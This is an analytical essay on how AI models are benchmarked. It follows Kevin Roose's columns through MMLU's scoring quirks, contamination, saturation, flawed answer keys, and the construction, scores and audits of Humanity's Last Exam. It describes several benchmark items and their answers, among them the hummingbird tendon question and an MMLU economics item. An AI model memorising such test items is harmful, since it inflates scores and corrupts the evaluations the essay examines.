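# Kevin Roose on Measuring AI and Humanity's Last Exam

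## How AI models are tested, and what Roose found wrong in April 2024

In April 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, published "A.I. Has a Measurement Problem", a column arguing that nobody could reliably say how capable the leading AI models were. In January 2025 he reported on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test that researchers built because older tests had become too easy for the models.

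Most of the argument is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. The best known in 2024 was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, US history and elementary mathematics. Every question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. People without special training, hired through an online job marketplace, got 34.5%. The figure for experts, 89.8%, is a rough estimate that combines the scores of top test-takers (the 95th percentile) on the real exams behind the questions with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "an educated guess" where no such scores existed.

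To score a model, a program typically shows it five sample questions with their answers (a "five-shot" prompt), then the real question, and compares the model's choice with the answer key. Testers determine that choice in different ways. The original MMLU code used the probability the model gave each of the four letters. Some companies don't expose those probabilities, so Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, used whatever letter the model wrote. Anthropic's Claude 3 models kept replying in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter.

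### The diagnosis

Roose's case comes down to five premises:

1. AI companies need not submit a model for testing before they release it.
2. Each test covers only a narrow slice of ability.
3. Companies administer the same test in different ways, so their scores don't compare.
4. A benchmark's questions or answers can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. This is data contamination, and in Roose's terms it lets models cheat.
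5. Models are outgrowing the tests.

From these he concluded that users, regulators and developers are all left guessing. Users can't tell which model suits which job, and a government has little to go on when it asks whether a model is dangerous. As for the developers, the AI investor Nathan Benaich told Roose that most of them really judge models by "vibes". (Roose also proposed remedies, mainly more testing by governments and other outsiders.)

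The premises are not equally important. The first, about the law, was true. In April 2024, no American statute required companies to submit chatbots for testing before release. Whether that matters depends on how far one can trust the companies' own numbers, so the first premise's importance depends on the third.

### Gemini Ultra's 90%

In December 2023 Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90% on MMLU. Google listed the score on its Gemini web page beside 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, and presented Gemini as the first model to beat the experts. According to a footnote, the earlier models' evaluations used different prompting techniques.

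The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), explains what the difference was. For the 90.04% score, Gemini Ultra worked through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning. If enough of the 32 attempts agreed, their shared answer counted. If not, the model fell back on the single answer it rated likeliest, with no written reasoning. Google picked the threshold for "enough" on a separate set of validation questions. GPT-4's 86.4% was OpenAI's own published figure, from an ordinary five-shot prompt. To its credit, Google also printed the missing halves of the comparison:

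| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| 32 reasoned attempts per question | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |

The winner depends on the method, and the margin is nearly the same either way. The web page took one number from each row, which widened Gemini's lead to 3.6 points. The claim about human experts is even weaker. Gemini Ultra beat the expert score by only about a quarter of a point, that score was partly a guess, and with the five-shot prompt the model fell six points short of it.

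A buyer comparing two products needs both numbers from the same row, and Mai and Liang objected for this reason that Google's comparison was not controlled. It isn't obvious which row is fairer. Letting a model reason before it answers seems reasonable, since people use models that way, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot the same question 32 times.

Mai and Liang then reran the whole test on 25 models, with the same five examples per subject and prompts as uniform as the models allowed. Their scores differed from the companies' by as much as five points. All eight closed models in their table scored lower than their makers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, while 13 of the 17 models with downloadable weights scored slightly higher. This doesn't show that closed companies pad their results, because one plain prompt won't suit every model and a company has every reason to find the prompt that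 suits its own. But the differences were large enough to change the ranking. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 led Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B by a point on the reported figures (78.5% to 77.5%) but trailed it by almost four in the rerun (73.5% to 77.4%).

OpenAI and Google had tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on internal snapshots that outsiders couldn't use, and many model papers left out the details of the prompts. Outsiders who doubted the scores couldn't repeat the tests.

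### A narrow slice

The second premise is nearly true by definition, since no test of 57 academic subjects measures whether a model can, say, keep track of a customer's order. The important question is how badly a score on the tested abilities misleads about the rest. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that models with comparable accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), still disagreed with each other on many questions. Two models can each score 80% without getting the same questions right, and someone who chooses between them by overall score won't see the difference.

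*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded every time across its variants. One model had a gap of 80 points between what it could do at least once and what it did reliably. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception, so the finding may not apply directly to a text test like MMLU. It still goes further than Roose did, by showing that the usual single-try score doesn't measure how reliably a model succeeds, even on the skills a test covers.

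### Contamination

Contamination can happen without the intent that the word "cheat" suggests. Companies train models on enormous amounts of web text, and the students who helped collect MMLU's questions took them from freely available sources online, so training data could have included them from the start.

Google's Gemini report gives an unusually concrete measurement of how exposure to test material can raise a score. Google had searched its training data for benchmark questions and removed them, but it still found enough contamination afterwards that it declined to report results on one test, LAMBADA. For another, the common-sense test HellaSwag, it trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web extracts corresponding to the test's practice questions, which are separate from the questions that count. The model then scored 96.0%, compared with an official score of 87.8% with the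 contaminated material removed. The two runs used different numbers of sample questions in the prompt, so the eight-point gap isn't purely the effect of exposure. But GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the same one-example prompt that produced the 96.0%, so a trivial amount of extra training could have decided which company claimed first place.

That means contamination could make any close ranking unreliable. It is much harder to tell how much it inflated a particular MMLU score, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data.

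### Saturation

The last premise has been tested the most systematically. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, chosen largely from those that recur in major AI developers' reports.

For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If *R* is the result, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²). It runs from 0, where the top models' scores clearly differ, to 1, where chance could account for all the differences between them. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated (0.7 or more), and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

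The exact count is somewhat doubtful because it depends on how the formula treats the number of questions, *n*. The uncertainty in a score normally shrinks as *n* grows, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of *n* in place of *n* to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. For a test with 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU's scored portion, where the best model gets 90% and the fifth-best 88%, their formula gives an index of about 0.79, which is highly saturated. With plain *n* the index is practically zero, because a two-point gap on 14,000 questions is far more than luck would produce. In their own sensitivity check, switching to plain *n* barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than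 others, but weaker evidence that "nearly half" are saturated.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five, though that trend alone wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less likely to be saturated. Tests written or curated by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference.

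Keeping the questions private apparently didn't slow saturation either. This is surprising, since secrecy is the standard defense against contamination, and Akhtar and colleagues advise test builders not to rely on it alone. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizable benefit. And although a private test will still saturate as models improve, people may have more reason to believe its scores.

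Akhtar and colleagues point out that a saturated test is not necessarily a failure. If the test was valid, saturation may just mean that models have learned to do what it measures. Roose's fifth premise is accurate as a description, but it supports his conclusion only where tests saturate faster than anyone replaces them, or where they saturate for bad reasons.

### Wrong answer keys

Some test questions and official answers are wrong, a fault that the five premises leave out and that turned out to be large. Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked MMLU questions by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analyzed. Some errors were clerical, such as a question whose source gave the answer as B while MMLU's key had C. Other questions lacked the context needed to answer them. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of questions in the whole test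 contain an error. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centered AI model, notes that this is enough to change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects.

On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that used AI models to find errors in MMLU. They put 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer, against the key, on 69 questions. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a different option. Gema and colleagues had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, and 29 were new.

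One question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. In the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports, and US production doesn't change.

Unanimous disagreement among the models is a strong sign here that an answer key is wrong, but it misses many errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 wrong keys that Gema and colleagues had already corrected. All 12 models disagreed with only 34 of those, so this check would have missed the other 51. Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions. That is compatible with the 6.49% estimate, which also counts ambiguous and incomplete questions.

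Such agreement is also not proof, because models share misconceptions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined a test with images and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the rate would have been 26% or 27%. The 63 keys count as errors because people checked them.

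Flawed questions can have little effect on how models rank. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, dropped 125 questions that an AI auditor had flagged. Every model gained two or three points, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed the same except that one tie was broken. Flawed questions matter a great deal when the score is used to judge how good a model is, and they matter more as models improve. A model that scores 90% on MMLU is missing ten points, and flawed questions could account for up to six of them. The distortion can be bigger on harder tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed the questions, the reference answers and the grading, and most of the supposed model errors they audited were faults in the test. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one condensed-matter benchmark rose from 61.0% to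 87.2%.

Replacing a worn-out test doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. MMLU-Pro increased the number of answer options from four to ten, and a language model wrote the extra wrong answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a mathematics question in which the conversion left 198.7 marked as correct, although the right answer, 209.1, was also among the options.

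### MMLU's shelf life

Hendrycks told Roose that MMLU probably had "another year or two of shelf life", which would have kept it useful until between April 2025 and April 2026. That estimate was optimistic for comparing the best models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks co-authored, introduced a successor to MMLU in January 2025, nine months after the column.

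Arguably, that time had already run out when he gave the estimate. Anthropic reported 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI 86.4% for GPT-4. That 0.4-point gap means nothing on a test where changing the prompt can move a score by several points and more than 6% of the questions are flawed. MMLU still worked for weaker models, and scores in Mai and Liang's rerun of May 2024 ranged from 29.5% to 84.6%. So the estimate holds up for choosing among small or cheap models, but fails for the frontier models that Roose was mostly writing about. The 2020 paper had described the test more optimistically, as "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost."

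### The Turing test

Roose also wrote that AI systems could already pass the Turing test easily, as a sign of how far they had surpassed the old tests. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run a series of trials that can be used to check Roose's claim.

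The study available when Roose wrote was *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), in which the best version of GPT-4 passed in fewer than half of its games, well below the rate for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) appeared a month after the column. Its judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, which is close to chance and explains the title, but they correctly identified real people as human 67% of the time. In both studies, a judge talked to one partner and gave a verdict.

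Turing's own version is harder for the machine to pass, because the judge questions a person and a machine side by side and has to choose between them. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a month after Roose's column, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o was included as a baseline and might have done better with a better prompt. Jones and Bergen describe their result as the first empirical evidence of any system passing a standard three-party test. Roose's claim was about a year early, and the eventual pass depended on telling the model to act like a person.

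## How Humanity's Last Exam was built, and what Roose reported

In April 2024, Roose had argued that the existing tests measured AI badly. He returned to the subject in January 2025 with a column called "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out". In the opening line, which NextDraft's *Machine Learning Curve* quotes, he told readers they had a new reason to be nervous because "some of the smartest humans in the world" were struggling to write tests that AI systems couldn't pass. According to the column's summary line, the creators of Humanity's Last Exam thought "we may soon lose the ability" to make tests hard enough.

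The first of those claims describes the present, and the second is a forecast. The records of how the exam was made provide a fairly good way to check the first.

### Musk's complaint and the name

Roose also reported that Hendrycks got the idea for the exam from a conversation with Elon Musk, whose company xAI he advises, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a wiki entry that cites the column. Musk thought existing tests were too easy. He called MMLU's questions "undergrad level" and wanted ones that "a world-class expert could do". MMLU was Hendrycks's own test, and he and his colleagues had estimated that experts would get about 90% of it right, so the complaint was reasonable.

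The project's working title was something like "The Last Stand", which the organizers dropped as too apocalyptic. The name they chose still makes a large claim, and they have since retreated from part of it. Phan and colleagues described the exam in the abstract of their 2025 preprint as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", meaning that each question has one agreed answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, leaves out "final" and mostly calls the test HLE.

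### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

On September 16, 2024, the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, asked experts around the world for their hardest questions. Five months earlier, Hendrycks had estimated that MMLU would last another year or two. Days before the call, OpenAI had previewed o1, a model that "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks", Hendrycks said in BusinessWorld's *AI experts ready ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ to stump powerful technology*. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* promised the most difficult public AI benchmark in the world. The Deccan Herald (2024) reported that the organizers expected at least 1,000 questions and wanted none about weapons.

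They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper, which was the only reward for most contributors. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

Contributors had to submit each question with a short answer and a detailed solution. Several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, tried the question before any person reviewed it. A question that called for an exact answer went on to human review only if every model failed. Phan and colleagues allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, because a model can pick the right option by chance.

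Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the best available models failed, fewer than one for every five attempts. This is probably the best evidence for Roose's opening line, though it is rough, because anyone could try and each reworded question counted as another attempt. Contributors wrote all of these questions in the two months the call was open, so people in late 2024 could still produce them in large numbers, though it was hard work.

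Some of those 13,000 questions were bad, though. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so this kind of filter lets through flawed questions as well as hard ones. Human reviewers, who all had graduate degrees in their fields, were responsible for catching the flawed ones. In the first round, one to three reviewers commented on each question and helped its author improve it, which left about 6,000 candidates. In the second, organizers and trained experts chose the final set. However, Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

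The result was a public set of 2,500 questions and a smaller private one. The private set is meant to detect overfitting, the inflated scores that contamination produces. If a model scored 60% on the public questions and 40% on private ones of equal difficulty, the gap would be a strong sign that it had seen the public ones. But Phan and colleagues state on the exam's leaderboard page, which carries an update from September 2026, that they do not report any scores on the private set.

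### Why early reports say 3,000

Early coverage gives a different size for the exam. Quartz wrote of "more than 3,000" questions, and Scale AI said 3,000 when it announced the results in January 2025. That was accurate at the time. The organizers then ran a bounty program until March 21, 2025, paying people who found serious errors, and removed the correctly flagged questions.

They also looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model failed a question on its own but got it right with a search tool, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find online and removed the question if it was. They drew some replacements from a backup pool. The public set shrank from 2,700 questions before the last of this cleaning to 2,500 when the organizers declared it final on April 3, 2025, but the models' scores hardly changed.

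### What is on the exam

Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions. Biology and medicine make up 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences together 9%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%, with 9% in other fields. The organizers emphasized mathematics to test reasoning that carries over to other subjects. But this makes the overall score a weaker measure of breadth than the list of over a hundred subjects suggests, since a model could get 41% by solving every mathematics problem and missing everything else.

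The best-known sample question is about hummingbirds. They have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, inside the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. The contributor asked how many paired tendons this bone supports.

That makes the question easy to mark but hard to look up. The bone has no everyday name to search for, and searching the technical terms would turn up, at best, specialist anatomy papers. Even with the right paper, a reader might have to follow a description of the tail closely enough to count the tendons. Another question requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription written in Palmyrene, an ancient script. The guidelines explicitly allowed trivia and local customs, so a question could qualify because few people know the answer, even if it takes little reasoning.

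About 14% of the questions include an image the model has to understand, and 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest need an exact answer. The model writes out its reasoning, a final answer and how confident it is. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares that answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a different marking model or prompt could judge borderline cases, such as rounded answers, differently, and they encourage testers to document which model and prompt they use. Roose had complained in 2024 that companies ran the same test in different ways, and automatic marking adds another possible difference.

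### Writing a question

An economist who got at least one question accepted described the process in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The models were harder to beat than the economist had expected, partly because the organizers used the strongest ones available and the economist was used to free versions. The top models had little trouble with unusually tricky tables of regression results. Often several models got a question wrong but one got it right, which was enough to disqualify the question.

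The economist's son suggested hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 4 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × 4⁴, or 27,648. They found fairly low numbers whose hyperfactorials every model got wrong, but the human reviewers rejected the question as too simple. The rules excluded trick questions, straightforward calculations and anything that ordinary people could easily answer, even if all the models failed.

So a question had to be hard for both the models and most people. This makes the exam more respectable, since nobody can blame the models' failures on silly puzzles. It also means the exam deliberately leaves out mistakes on questions that a third grader could answer, so an HLE score doesn't reflect them. The economist noticed that a model could outperform PhDs in the relevant field on one question and then do worse than a third grader on the next.

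SciTechDaily reported that a professor at Texas A&M University wrote 73 of the 2,500 public questions. The average contributor wrote two or three.

### The first scores

Phan and colleagues give these results for the models of the time on the final set of questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
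| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | 73% |

All five models are long out of date. The scores are also less dramatic than they look, because the exam usually excluded questions that the first four models could answer.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts write 100 questions, and a model always gets 50 right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 60%. Removing every question it answers correctly on a first try eliminates the 50 it always gets right and about 10 of the uncertain ones, leaving 40. The model then gets about 5 of those 40 right, so its score falls to 12.5% even though its ability hasn't changed.

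The example also explains why the opening scores weren't zero. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a model that failed during the filtering can succeed later. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o, for instance, is 35 questions out of 2,500. Scale AI quoted its research director, Summer Yue, as saying that even the few correct answers could result from randomness.

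GPT-4o scored 2.7%, which is worse than someone might do by guessing. If every multiple-choice question had exactly five options, a person who guessed at those and skipped the rest would score 4.8% on the whole exam. Questions with more options would lower that somewhat. We would expect a score as low as GPT-4o's if the filter had kept the questions whose wrong options models were most likely to choose.

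Selection doesn't fully explain the low scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025, after submissions had closed, so R1 can't have helped to filter the questions. It still got only 8.5%, about the same as o1. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so R1 would often have got the same questions wrong as o1. But R1's score is better evidence than the other four scores that the exam was hard for the models of early 2025.

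### Calibration error

The last column of the table shows calibration error, the gap between each model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 10 right, its calibration error is 80 percentage points. A well-calibrated model with the same accuracy would give about 10% confidence.

Real models vary their confidence, so the researchers used a root-mean-square version, which groups answers by stated confidence, squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and 10% are right in each half, the gaps are 80 and 40 points. The error is √((80² + 40²)/2), or about 63. A plain average would be 60, because squaring gives larger gaps more weight.

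Because accuracy was so low, the calibration errors in the table are close to the models' stated confidence. GPT-4o got more than 97% of the questions wrong, while its stated confidence was typically around 90%. On the leaderboard page, Phan and colleagues call the combination of low accuracy and high calibration error strong evidence that the models were confabulating, or making up answers instead of recognizing that they couldn't answer correctly.

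That reading is probably too strong, because the filter also inflates calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions would get 900 right. On an exam made only of the 100 it missed, it would be 90% sure and always wrong, a calibration error of 90 points. R1 wasn't used to choose the questions, so its 73% calibration error is a more reliable sign of overconfidence than the 83% to 89% for the models that were.

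## What a high score on the exam shows

The headline of Roose's January 2025 column, "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out", implies that because the exam samples expert knowledge, a model that passes it has an expert's abilities and is therefore cause for alarm. HLE has no pass mark, so "passes" is open to interpretation, but scores have now risen far enough to test each step of this argument.

### Scores since the launch

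Scores without tools roughly tripled in 2025, from about 8% for the best models in January to 25.3% for GPT-5, which came out in August. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that writes reports, had scored slightly higher in February, when OpenAI reported 26.6%. But it could search the web and run code.

By early 2026 the difference that tools made was large enough to reorder the models, as the scores collected in Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full* show:

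| Model, February 2026 | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 34.5% | 45.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 30.1% | 50.2% |

Kimi came last of the three without tools and first with them. Either ranking could suit a given buyer, but a headline score that doesn't mention tools is close to useless. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, along with blogs and papers that discuss its questions, so a model with web search may find an answer instead of working it out. Some companies filter such pages from the search results, and Zoom puts a badge next to their scores.

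Anthropic's Claude models have the highest scores since then. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, both with tools. Among models without tools, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in August with 55.5% on the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. That score covers only the 2,158 questions without images, on which models tend to do slightly better than on the full exam.

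The top score has nearly stopped rising. AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% in April 2026, so new models added 0.3 points in five months.

### The forecast of 50%

In the first version of their paper, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025.

If tools count, the forecast of 50% was off by about a month. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed 50% on the full exam just after the deadline, and AI Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% on February 5, 2026. If a score on only the text questions is enough, the forecast came true early, because xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy with tools in July 2025. If only the full exam without tools counts, the forecast missed by more, since Gemini 3 Pro was still at 37.5%. The forecast was a good one, given that it predicted a fivefold or sixfold increase within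 a year.

The exam was also a leading benchmark for only a short time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped HLE from the index it uses to rank models, and now lists it among its "legacy" tests. The replacement is HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that the Center for AI Safety publishes. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, which calls the set "refined and updated". Scores on it aren't comparable with older HLE scores, because the mix of questions differs. The questions are also public, so contamination remains possible.

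### Wrong answers in the key

An exam can't measure expert knowledge well if its answers are wrong. HLE's reviewers didn't have to check long solutions in full, and several groups have since looked for errors that the review missed.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have only made a few atoms of oganesson, which vanish in under a second, and it may not be a gas. The exam's organizers later had experts recheck a similar group of questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

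Physics has a similar problem. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One of these applies Basquin's law, a formula for how metal weakens under repeated loads, and requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer is based on ten million. One million is equally standard, but a model that uses it gets no credit.

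The largest check is Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, which covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged whether each question was well posed and its answer correct. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, to flag cases where they and the key strongly disagreed. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and a further group of experts made the final decision. The results were:

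- 668 questions were sound as released.
- 1,143 needed repairs, which the researchers made.
- 689 remained uncertain.

The share of the exam that is wrong must be below 73%. If only 668 questions had usable answers, a perfect expert would score about 27%, but GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% without tools. The repairs also covered faults in the worked solutions, which don't affect anyone's score. Zhai and colleagues only attempted repairs in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. About a fifth of the exam lies outside those fields, so many of the 689 questions may be uncertain only because nobody had a reliable way to check them.

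The change in scores gives a better idea of how many faults mattered. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.35% on the original exam to 43.3% on the revised one, a gain of about 250 correct answers. On the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, it rose 38 points, from 14.44% to 52.48%. If its results on everything else stayed the same, there must have been roughly 650 such questions (250 divided by 0.38), about 26% of the exam.

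There are two reasons for caution. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the eight they compared, though that probably doesn't explain a ten-point gain for a competitor's model. The more serious concern is that AI models helped flag faults and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they gave the models' answers too much credit, the new answer key would favor models in general.

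Wrong keys put a ceiling on everyone's score. If a fraction *w* of the official answers is wrong, an expert who answers every question correctly scores 1 − *w*:

| Estimate of wrong answers | A perfect expert's score |
|---|---|
| 16% (physics review) | 84% |
| 26% (implied by GPT-5.2's gains) | 74% |
| 29% (FutureHouse, chemistry and biology) | 71% |

The middle row is a little too low for the exam as a whole, since some badly worded questions still had correct official answers. With a ceiling somewhere between 74% and 84%, Claude Fable 5.1's 65% would be 77% to 88% of the marks available. A model can score above the ceiling by matching wrong official answers, either because it makes the same mistake as the question's author or because it finds the answer online, but neither is much evidence of expertise.

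The errors also affect the 50% forecast. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and scored 45.5% with tools. If correcting the answer key would have raised that score by close to ten points, a model did pass 50% before the year ended, but its reported score was lower because of errors in the key.

Other benchmarks have had errors on this scale too. The research institute Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. Perhaps this should have been expected, since few people can check the hardest questions. After the corrections, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which would have been impossible if a quarter of the answers were wrong.

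### From exam results to expert ability

Suppose someone corrected every wrong answer in the exam and a model then scored 95%. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously. The exam consists of structured problems with known answers, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding which problem to attempt and noticing when an approach has failed.

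Even for the problems on the exam, a correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the marking doesn't cover the model's reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had three frontier models write out solutions to 79 of the physics questions and checked both the reasoning and the answers. The models reached the right answer in 154 of 237 solutions, but 24 of those 154 contained a genuine error in the reasoning. These labels are debatable, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. A professor marking a person's exam would usually take off marks for such an error.

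Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, object that once the exam is public, companies can optimize their models for it. A rising score then shows that models have become better at the exam, but not necessarily at anything else. Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks, has the same worry, and in September 2026 it gave more weight to tests with private questions "to prevent gaming". Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the industry has a much clearer method for raising scores than for building meaningful tests.

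The objection is right that an HLE score doesn't carry over reliably to other work. OpenAI's September table makes it possible to compare four models on HLE, on FrontierMath's hardest tier and on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific research tasks that a model carries out on a computer:

| Model | HLE, with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
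| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8% | 87.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 73.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 97.6% | 64.6% |

GPT-6 Astra is last on HLE and first on the other two tests. Fable 5.1 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5 on the research tasks but only 1.2 points higher on HLE. OpenAI chose which tests to include, and four models are too few to show a general pattern. But someone who used HLE to pick a research assistant from this list would have picked the wrong one, judging by Terminal-Bench Science. Wrong answers in HLE's answer key may be part of the reason, because they shrink the score differences between models near the top.

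The exam doesn't show research ability, but that doesn't mean the models lack it. In 2026, much better evidence came from outside any exam. Mathematicians had known since 2014 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that to 240. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra helped bring it down to 186. The model also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. The same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

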